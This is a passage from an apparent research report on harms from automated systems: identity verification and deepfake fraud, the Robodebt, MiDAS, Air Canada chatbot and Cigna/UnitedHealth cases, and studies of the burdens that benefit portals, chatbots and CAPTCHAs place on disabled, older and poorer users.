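GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025) describes a rising risk of identity theft, fed by breaches of personal data. In 2023, GAO estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment programmes during the pandemic, or 11 to 15% of the benefits paid. That is far below the $400 billion that ID.me's chief executive had suggested. Asking only for a name, birth date and Social Security number is a weak defence because criminals can buy all three.

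Forgery is also getting easier. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) cites a Reddit post showing a convincing AI-generated selfie with an identity card. Remote checks miss some of the protections built into documents. An official holding a passport can feel raised printing and look for ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, as *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) notes, but a phone photo captures neither.

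Some defences add no work for the applicant. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examines whether a phone's motion sensors can help expose a fake video, because a hand holding a real phone moves in ways a substituted video does not reproduce. The result is early, as the study collected only 375 recordings from 30 people.

The share of applicants who are fraudsters heavily affects whether a check mainly stops fraudsters or honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a benefit and the software stops 90% of impostors (an invented figure). The false rejection rates are those of the best and worst products in GSA's test.

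| Impostors among applicants | False rejection rate | Honest people rejected | Impostors rejected | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.5% | 10,290 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 2% | 53.1% | 52,038 | 1,800 | 97% |
| 15% | 10.5% | 8,925 | 13,500 | 40% |
| 15% | 53.1% | 45,135 | 13,500 | 77% |

With the best product, most of the people rejected are honest unless more than about 10% of applicants are impostors. Pandemic unemployment claims may have passed that level, but GAO's figure measures money, not applicants, and includes people who lied about their work under their own names. A selfie check cannot detect that kind of lie, just as fingerprint checks in Jharkhand could not detect when people received less than their full ration.

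A check can be worthwhile even if it rejects more honest people than impostors, because an honest person can try again or prove their identity another way. Suppose the benefit is worth $5,000. In the first row of the table, the check prevents $9 million in fraud. If more than 1,800 of the 10,290 honest people it rejects, or about 17%, give up for good, their losses exceed the fraud prevented. In the third row, the check would prevent more fraud than honest people would lose, even if all those rejected gave up.

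An agency therefore needs to know how many of the honest people it rejects never get through. GSA's test could not measure this because its participants were not applying for anything. The number depends largely on what happens after the rejection, and a four-hour wait for a video call will make more people give up than a short one. If better forgeries meant the software caught only 45% of impostors, losses to honest people would exceed the fraud prevented once about 9% of those wrongly rejected gave up. A stricter threshold would catch more forgeries but also reject more honest people.

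## Inquiries, lawsuits and court rulings

Inquiries and lawsuits sometimes reveal what an organisation knew about its automated system's failures and how much work it took to correct one, because a commission or a judge can order the organisation to hand over its documents. Experiments can measure how often a system fails people, but they seldom provide this information. The records contain findings, admissions and accusations, and a claim in a complaint is much weaker evidence than a fact the other side has conceded.

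### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's total. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government used software to check those reports against tax office income data, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method, called income averaging. The software divided a person's income evenly over a longer period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

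Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging treats this as $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the person appears to have been overpaid $450 each fortnight, or $5,850 in all, but owes nothing. The method works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

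Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips or bank statements from years earlier. If they did not reply or could not supply enough evidence, the department treated the averaged figure as correct and raised a debt. It then recovered the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

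Early versions of the letters also steered people away from staff by sending them to an online portal and leaving out the phone number of the compliance team that handled the reviews. They did not make clear that the department would average a person's income if the person did not reply. Staff sometimes sent people who went to an office for help back to the portal.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is nearly A$2,000 each on average. The government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for more than $14,000, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

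The tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected income averaging many times, but each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, so no higher court could make a ruling that covered everyone. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

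The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In late 2014, lawyers inside the social services department warned that averaging people's income might not fit the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a minute that noted the department's view that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The wider package was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

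These documents can help distinguish intent from neglect. They suggest that officials set aside a legal problem to get a saving through cabinet. They are weaker evidence that anyone planned to profit from people failing to answer letters, although the scheme's design had that effect.

The government had settled the class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. Many of the commission's documents had been missing from that case, and in September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to argue that named officials had committed misfeasance in public office, meaning that the officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or did not care whether it was, and foresaw the harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation and A$73.5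 million for legal and administrative costs, on top of the first payment. Lawyers for the class have put total redress at more than A$2.4 billion, Information Age reports, but that sum appears to include about A$1.76 billion in cancelled debts that most victims should never have owed.

Getting compensation also takes paperwork. Class members had to register, and about 125,000 did. People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000, but only if they satisfy the administrator that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone seeking more must submit details and supporting evidence, and the last of those payments may not arrive until July 2028.

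The government has admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. The claim that officials knew they were breaking the law never went to trial. The judge called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration", but he did so when approving a settlement, and he noted that misfeasance is hard to prove.

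### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had started using a similar method nearly two years before Australia. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had wrongly drawn unemployment pay. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the $52 million system automatically flagged tens of thousands of people and that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a human double-check the results.

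MiDAS compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. It could spread those wages evenly over the quarter, so a person who worked for six weeks and was then unemployed for seven might seem to have worked throughout. The Australian system demanded repayment, but MiDAS also treated a mismatch between the claim and the wage report as possible fraud.

The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often by posting it to their online account, and allowed about ten days for a reply. Many claimants had found work and stopped claiming long before, so they had no reason to log in. If the agency received no answer, the system recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a mistaken claim for $2,000 could become a bill for $10,000 before interest. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment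 Fraud* (2022) acknowledges that the state collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. Some people first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their pay, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

The agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided with no human involvement and found that 93% were not fraud. A wider review later put the error rate at about 85% for fully automated findings and about 44% where staff had played some part. Staff seem to have caught many false accusations, or perhaps had clearer cases to begin with, but they still approved many wrong findings, which matters for remedies that rely on human review.

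Grant Bauserman, Teddy Broe and others sued in 2015. The state argued that they had waited too long, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim ran from when the state took a person's money. The ruling let the case continue but excluded people whose money the state had taken too early to meet that deadline. In 2022 the same court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The two sides announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

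About 3,000 people shared the settlement and received more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them, Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The average payment was about $6,700 before legal fees. These people were a small part of the total affected, which the agency first estimated at more than 40,000, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), a report by the Lansing news service MIRS. The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything for those they could "properly represent, given the limitations set forth by the (Michigan) Supreme Court". The agency refunded many others separately after its reviews, but refunds do not cover the loss of a home or the effects of a bankruptcy.

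People who could join the settlement had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and claim forms by 14 April, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). People who had lost money because they missed one form therefore had to find and return others.

Most of the important facts about MiDAS are no longer in dispute. The agency identified the false accusations in its own review, and the state has conceded that nobody checked the system's conclusions. Because the case settled, no court determined how the false accusations had harmed people beyond the money taken from them.

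### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot that only answers questions can also cost people money. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which did not allow applications after travel.

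Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an agent said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for a total of $1,630.36 and asked for the reduction six days after the first booking. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails from December into February. Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, the completed refund form and a death certificate. On 8 February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund. At some point it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

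Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a much-repeated phrase that is his summary, not the airline's wording. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there.

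The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The dispute was mostly about reasonable reliance, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, or know which part to trust.

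He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had asked for $880 but left out the taxes and charges that would also have applied to the cheaper tickets. The decision came 15 months after the flight.

The facts in Moffatt's case are better established than in most disputes over what a bot said, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot and the airline had admitted the error in writing. A person who got the same advice from a voice bot would usually have no record of it. The legal reasoning is less secure, because Air Canada relied on a contract term without supplying its text and gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A better-prepared defence might have produced a different result, for example if the contract clearly excluded such claims.

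Courts are free to ignore the ruling because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. The publication still treats the case as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Five days after the ruling, in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. He expected many similar cases to follow. Few people would hire a lawyer over $650, so probably few of these cases will reach a higher court, where a ruling would carry more weight.

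### Cigna and UnitedHealth

The lawsuits against two American health insurers concern far larger sums, and much less of the evidence has been tested. In both, patients argue that software made decisions the insurer had promised to leave to medical staff.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the treatment on a bill matches the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. Using internal documents and accounts from former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the company's doctors signed off on denials without opening the patients' files. One former doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." Patients then sued in California, alleging that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which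 works out to about 100 hours in total.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law. Whether a doctor considered each claim, as the plan terms allegedly promised, matters more than what the software is called.

The patients first had to prove that PxDx had handled their claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) records that a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely hides its use of the system, but offered no evidence. The judge therefore found that PxDx had not processed those three people's claims, and they could not sue over its use.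 A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did have a letter that mentioned PxDx, about a denial in 2018. Cigna argued that he had sued too late, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 investigation.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims for breach of duty and unfair competition go ahead because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to assess medical need. By late August 2026, after another plaintiff had withdrawn, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that the plaintiffs planned to ask for class status on 29 October. Trial was set for 30 November 2027. A second suit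 about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

The UnitedHealth case concerns care after a hospital stay under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. A program called nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide coverage in place of doctors, and that employees who deviated from it risked being fired. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the company has said that the tool only guides staff and families about what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

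Correcting a denial takes more steps here than in any of the other cases. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), a patient appeals to an independent review organisation, then asks the same organisation to reconsider, then goes before an administrative judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. In the meantime, the patient must pay for the care or go without it. Some plaintiffs paid and others went without, and they allege that denials led to worsening injuries and deaths.

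None of the plaintiffs had finished all four stages of appeal, which would normally bar them from suing. They alleged that finishing was practically impossible. They said that when a patient won, UnitedHealth promptly issued a new denial and the patient had to start again, and that when an appeal neared the end, the company paid, leaving no final decision for a court to review. The judge treated these allegations as true, as courts must at this point in a lawsuit, and waived the requirement. Federal law blocked five of the seven claims. The two that survived rest on the insurance contract, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

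In March 2026 another judge on the case ordered UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017 about nH Predict's purpose, its expected savings, staff incentives and the work of the company's AI review board. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and its developer, naviHealth, in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool may have contributed to the increase, but UnitedHealth changed its whole review process at the same time, much as Indiana had done with its welfare offices. The order did not settle whether the tool decides coverage at all.

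As of May 2026, the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask for class status, and the case was due to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings shows that the court has since issued several more scheduling orders, the latest on 18 September. No court has ruled on whether either insurer's use of software was unlawful.

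### Why the number of appeals matters

The case against Cigna depends partly on how few patients appeal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the complaint as alleging that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims, while the rest pay the bill or go without the treatment. If that is right, Cigna could wrongly deny claims and still keep most of the money it saved by doing so.

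Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims and 3,000 of those denials are mistakes. At the alleged appeal rate of 0.2%, 20 people appeal. Even if all 20 succeed, 2,980 mistaken denials stand and the insurer keeps more than 99% of the money it saved through those mistakes. A company similarly profits from hassle in Dukes and Zhu's model of complaints desks.

Neither a low appeal rate nor a high success rate on appeal shows how many denials were wrong. Patients may accept a denial because it was correct, because the sum was small or because their doctor's office sorted out the bill. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. If so, UnitedHealth should have noticed the pattern. But people probably appeal when their case is strong, so the share of all denials that are mistaken could be far lower. Finding out would require an independent review of a random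 sample of denials, including uncontested ones, as auditors of American unemployment insurance already do. The documents the two insurers must produce may include internal checks of this kind.

### The harms that leave no court record

Only a fraction of the people affected by these systems took part in a legal case.

| Case | Affected | In the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | About 125,000 registered for the new settlement |
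| MiDAS | Upwards of 40,000 people, by the agency's first estimate | About 3,000 people |
| Air Canada | Unknown | 1 person |
| Cigna | More than 300,000 claims in two months, as alleged | 2 named plaintiffs, who want to represent a class |
| UnitedHealth | Unknown | 9 named plaintiffs in early 2025, who want to represent a class |

Robodebt's share is the highest, at 29% or less, and the case had unusual advantages. The government knew who the victims were and sent them notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A royal commission had already uncovered the documents. A litigation funder, which pays for a case in return for part of the proceeds, had funded the appeal and received A$35 million.

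Most complaints never get that far. People first have to know that a machine was involved, and insurers may deny that it was. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes how difficult it is for patients to prove otherwise. People also have to act within a time limit, which can expire before they learn of the problem, as it did for some of MiDAS's victims. The loss has to be large enough to justify the effort, or the claimant has to be as persistent as Moffatt. An organisation can also settle the strongest claims before they produce a ruling that would help anyone else.

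The surviving cases are therefore a poor guide to how often automated systems fail. People don't sue over a chatbot that gave the right answer or a data match that spared them a form, so court records make automation look worse than it usually is. The records also leave out the most common harms, such as an hour lost in a phone menu or a small refund that someone gave up on. Those harms may add up to more than the severe cases, but nobody can tell from lawsuits. Court records are much better evidence of what can go wrong, and of how long it can continue after people inside the organisation learn of it.

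Amy Pollick's dispute with PayPal involved one of the smaller harms, and it is public only because a newspaper columnist took it up. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) reports that hackers emptied her account of $125. PayPal's automated assistant said it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times, and she never reached anyone.

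Pollick spent two weeks trying to get the money back and wrote to PayPal's executive office, which did not reply. Elliott, who runs a consumer advocacy group and wants customers to have a legal right to reach a human, then contacted PayPal and got through to a person. The company phoned Pollick, apologised and returned the $125. Elliott's column gives her side of the story, so it does not establish why the transfer failed or how many other customers had the same problem.

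## What disabled, older and poorer users meet

People who lose a month's rent money because of a payroll error seldom go to court, but researchers can find them through food banks, welfare offices and community groups. They can then ask them what happened or watch them apply for benefits. Most of these studies are small, and most concern public benefits in countries where the state expects people to claim online.

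### When payday falls in the wrong month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It replaces six older benefits, and claimants deal with it mostly through an online account. Each month, software works out the payment from the claimant's circumstances and the wages employers have reported to the tax office. For *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) interviewed 44 claimants in Scotland, 20 of whom were disabled, and followed 25 people for six to twelve months by text or phone.

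Some claimants liked the monthly calculation. Under the old tax credits, people had to estimate their earnings and could end up in debt at the end of the year. But the software counts wages on the date they arrive, regardless of how many weeks of work they cover. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays and 12 monthly assessments a year, so one assessment includes two paydays.

Suppose a claimant would get £900 a month with no earnings, loses 55p of that for each pound earned, and earns £800 every four weeks. The payment is £460 in eleven months of the year and £20 in the month with two paydays, when the rent is still due. Annual figures would not show this drop, because the year's total of £5,080 is the same as if the wages were spread evenly.

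Fiona, one of the claimants, was paid every four weeks. When two paydays fell in the same month, Universal Credit treated eight weeks' wages as one month's and paid her less. She did not understand when this would happen, or that she would have to cover her own rent that month. When she phoned, staff told her to look at her online journal, which she had already said she could not follow. She borrowed money, went to food banks and ended up £600 behind on her rent. Robodebt had done the opposite, spreading people's wages over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

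Employers' mistakes can also reduce people's benefits. Tess's employer failed to report her pay one month and reported double the next, so her benefit fell to £100 and she had to apply for an emergency grant. She contacted her employer, the tax office and the benefits department, but none of them got the payment recalculated. This was the third time it had happened. Another claimant, Amy, found that officials would not consider her payslips and told her to wait for the tax office's data to change. Corrections took about two months. Bennett and colleagues argue that the usual list of learning, compliance and psychological costs leaves out the money people lose or have to borrow while they wait.

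The Universal Credit website caused other problems. For *Precarious Experiences* (2024), Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa interviewed 11 claimants and surveyed 66 more over a year that began in late summer 2020. The online identity check failed for most of them, so they had to go to a jobcentre, where one person spent nearly three and a half hours. To send a document, claimants had to write and ask for an upload link, and each link accepted only one file. One person who wanted to query a payment pressed "report a Fit Note" by mistake. The system then required a doctor's note, and they had to ask their doctor for one.

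The pandemic probably made some of these delays worse. Claimants also valued some things about the site, above all its written record of what officials had told them. Several trusted the phone helpline less because they thought nobody logged their calls.

### Ninety minutes at a terminal

Norway's welfare agency, NAV, steers people towards online forms even when they come to an office. For *Hvilke tjenester bør digitaliseres og hvordan?* (2024), a report on which services NAV should digitalise, Hofmann, Heggertveit and colleagues interviewed or held workshops with 194 people, 101 of them members of the public and most of the rest NAV staff. They also watched people apply in the offices. One of the four services they studied was financial assistance, a last-resort payment for people who cannot cover their living costs.

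One man asked at the desk for help applying for it. An adviser gave him a slip of instructions and pointed him to the computers without asking whether he could use one. He opened his bank's website and thought he could apply there until the researcher watching him explained the slip. He then asked for a paper form, and a second adviser said there wasn't one. The online form's first instruction was to answer in keywords, and he asked what a keyword was. He left after 90 minutes, having started five applications without noticing. The adviser told him to try again the following Monday.

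Better software might have caught the duplicate applications, but either adviser could have saved him most of the 90 minutes by sitting down with him. For *From Design To Distress*, Heggertveit and Hofmann (2026) gathered data on the same service from citizens and officials between 2021 and 2025. They conclude that office routines and dealings with staff cause burdens, as do weak digital skills and technical faults. *Administrative Burden in Digital Self-Service*, an earlier paper on the service, also found that frontline staff gave important help but could add burdens.

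Other people came to the offices because they were afraid of making a mistake. NAV's online forms usually require an answer in every field and warn that false information can lead to prosecution, whereas applicants can leave parts of the paper forms blank. Several people mentioned the 2019 scandal, when it emerged that Norway had wrongly prosecuted people for drawing benefits while elsewhere in Europe. Staff described applicants who had filled in the online form correctly once but did not dare do it alone again.

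When people phone NAV, it promises to call back within 48 hours, but anyone who misses two calls has to start again. Someone without a private place to talk may have to choose between discussing their finances in a supermarket queue and losing their turn.

Older people did not always fare worst. Norway's old-age pension had a high share of online applications and few enquiries. Hofmann and colleagues found that a typical pension case suits a digital form because the rules are clear and NAV already holds much of the data. Pensioners with unusual cases often had to use paper. Health problems in old age made the systems harder to use, but many young people struggled to use them too.

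*Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust* (Palukka, Koski and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions in Finland with 35 people recovering from mental illness, aged 28 to 55. One of them had no money, laptop or internet connection and had to travel five kilometres to a library to deal with benefits. But only a few older participants described trouble with digital tools. The group spoke more about having to send in bank statements every month, not knowing who was judging them, and a system with no category for someone both unemployed and unfit for work.

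Palukka and colleagues attribute much of this to self-service and automated decisions, but some of it seems to come from the benefit rules. A claimant who has to reapply every month would also have to do so in a paper system. Finland's benefits agency also says it automates only routine tasks and clear-cut decisions.

A chatbot can cause similar trouble over much smaller matters. Atlanta lets residents report potholes and missed rubbish collections to its 311 service by phone, online or through a chatbot. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, analysed 144 comments from chatbot users and asked 16 interviewees to try the bot while thinking aloud. The bot matched keywords and then made people choose from long lists. One user asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Another had to report a sidewalk problem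 as a street problem to open a case.

Most of the 16 had used the 311 service more than five times, and most showed an interest in civic affairs. People with less practice would probably find the chatbot harder to use. In Atlanta they can avoid it, since it handled only 2.58% of requests in 2024.

### Relatives, security guards and paid brokers

When people cannot complete a self-service task, someone else often completes it for them. *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service* (Rydén and de Andrade, 2023) compares Norway's welfare agency, NAV, with Brazil's social security agency, using 24 interviews with applicants and 24 observations in the two agencies' offices. In Norway, applicants who could not find an available member of staff asked other visitors, security guards and the researcher for help.

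Brazil restricted office visits in 2019, so people had to submit nearly all applications remotely. One applicant said it took 20 calls to book an appointment. The change brought more business to *despachantes*, brokers who deal with officials for a fee. One broker described the work as charity but said people who got their benefit would owe a tithe to the church. Rydén and de Andrade point out that these applicants are paying for help their taxes were meant to cover.

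In Britain the helpers were mostly relatives and advice workers. Universal Credit gives helpers no separate login, so claimants in Watson and colleagues' study shared theirs. One said her daughter could see everything in the account. Another had given a welfare adviser her username, password and memorable word. A helper with those details can do anything the claimant can, and the department cannot tell which of them acted. Claimants also turned to Facebook groups, and some used independent benefit calculators.

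Some people in Norway also cannot get BankID, the country's digital login, including immigrants without valid papers and some people with addictions or cognitive disabilities. One parent who worked full time had to visit the office of NAV, the welfare agency, for a son without BankID and post a form for him every fortnight. Some immigrant women left all contact with the agency to their husbands. Children came to the offices to interpret for their parents, but the researchers chose not to interview those families, so the study provides little information about the youngest helpers.

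Librarians and caseworkers do some of this work as part of their jobs, which leaves them less time for other tasks. Höglund Rydén and colleagues noted that nobody records the hours relatives spend. The agencies' own figures may even make the help look like a success, because when a daughter fills in an application on her father's account, he counts as one more citizen managing online.

### What a few dozen interviews can show

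Interviews are good at showing how a problem arises. One has to follow Fiona's case step by step to learn that an accurate calculation, made on the wrong dates, put her behind on her rent. Interviews cannot show how many other claimants are in her position, partly because of where the researchers looked.

| Study | Members of the public | Where researchers found them | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
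| Bennett and colleagues | 44 | Food banks, community centres, charity newsletters | Claimants who needed no help |
| Watson and colleagues | 77 | Posters, community groups, Twitter, a paid research panel | People who are rarely online |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 101 | Mainly NAV offices and phone lines | People who applied without trouble, and those who never tried |
| Rydén and de Andrade | 24 | Benefit offices in Norway and Brazil | The same groups |
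| Palukka and colleagues | 35 | A centre that trains former patients to support others | People too ill to attend |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 | Neighbourhood meetings and online groups | People with little interest in city affairs |

People who visit a benefits office have usually had a problem or expect one, so the office studies overstate how often self-service fails. They also leave out people who gave up at home, which understates it, and nobody knows which error is larger. People struggled with paper forms too, and without a comparison group the studies can't show whether self-service is harder. The Norwegian findings are less independent than they look, because Heggertveit, Hofmann and Rydén all worked on the same NAV project.

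A small random sample can be enough to find common problems, but it may miss those that affect only people with rare disabilities. If a fault affected one user in ten, a random sample of 44 users would have a 99% chance of including at least one person who had encountered it. The same sample would have a 92% chance of including nobody with a disability that affects one user in 500.

*Experiences of administrative burden in context* (2025) surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that Americans and Mexicans reported spending much more time dealing with government than people in Britain, Denmark or South Korea. Forty-four interviews could not have shown such a difference, but the survey figures do not show which step took the time. For rare disabilities, the best approach is often to examine the interface and ask who could not use it.

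### CAPTCHAs that shut people out

Blind people often use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a page or sends it to a braille display. It cannot read a picture that has no written description, and describing a CAPTCHA picture would also give bots the answer. Websites therefore offer an audio version, usually distorted speech over background noise.

W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the body that sets web standards, explains why audio tests are a poor substitute for picture tests. A sighted person can look at a picture for as long as necessary, but a listener has to catch each word as it plays. Few audio tests had a reliable replay button, so a listener who missed one word often got a new recording. The screen reader's speech may also overlap with the recording. W3C cites experiments in which blind users did better once they could control the audio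 without leaving the answer box.

A deafblind person can use neither the visual nor the audio version of a CAPTCHA. Someone with dyslexia may be unable to read the distorted letters, and someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, may fail a simple sum. People who don't read English also face a barrier, because most tests require it.

Making CAPTCHAs harder for machines makes them harder for disabled people first. The audio version was already a weak defence in 2021. W3C cites University of Maryland researchers who beat Google's audio test 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition. It also reports that reCAPTCHA had begun to refuse some users the audio version, even though the option appeared on screen.

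Checks that run in the background remove the task altogether. W3C welcomes this but warns that some of these checks collect a lot of personal data. They may also misjudge people whose browsing looks unusual, such as someone who moves around a page with the keyboard instead of a mouse.

### Voices, chat windows, clocks and cameras

Voice systems commonly treat a pause as the end of a caller's speech. A person who stutters may be silent in the middle of a word for longer than the system waits. The system then acts on half a sentence or asks the caller to start again, which can make the stutter worse. People whose speech is slurred by a stroke or cerebral palsy may not be understood even if they pause normally, because speech recognition works best on voices like those in its training recordings. A keypad option avoids both problems if the menu offers one.

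Many deaf people phone through a relay service, in which an operator speaks the caller's typed or signed words aloud, then types or signs the reply. Each exchange takes longer than usual, so an automated menu can move on before the caller has received the options. Checks that identify customers by voice cannot work, because the voice on the line is the operator's.

Chat windows spare people from speaking but can be hard to use with a screen reader. Replies appear above the typing box, but the screen reader stays in the box and does not mention them unless the developer has marked that part of the page for announcement. Otherwise, the user has to leave the box and hunt for the new text after every message. Replies that arrive a few words at a time can be worse, since the screen reader may start over with each addition. These problems can occur even on sites that formally comply with accessibility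 rules. Hofmann and colleagues found that blind people ran into obstacles on NAV's site although the agency had designed many of its services with accessibility in mind.

Time limits are hard on anyone who reads or types slowly, including many people with cognitive disabilities. A chat may close after a few minutes without a reply, and a form may log users out and discard their answers. The W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) generally require websites to let users switch off a time limit, lengthen it or ask for more time. Exceptions include live events such as auctions and time limits that are essential to the activity.

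In a face-matching check, a blind person has to frame their identity document and their face without seeing the screen, which is largely guesswork unless the app gives spoken directions. Some apps also ask the user to turn their head or keep still, which a tremor or paralysis can make impossible. A second attempt may fail for the same reason, so these users depend on the organisation offering another way to prove who they are.

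### What the accessibility rules cover

WCAG is voluntary unless a law requires it. It allows CAPTCHAs if the site states in text what the test is for and offers versions for different senses. A site with a picture test and an audio test can therefore meet this rule while shutting out deafblind users. Ireland's universaldesign.ie advises against CAPTCHAs in *Where possible, avoid the use of CAPTCHAs*.

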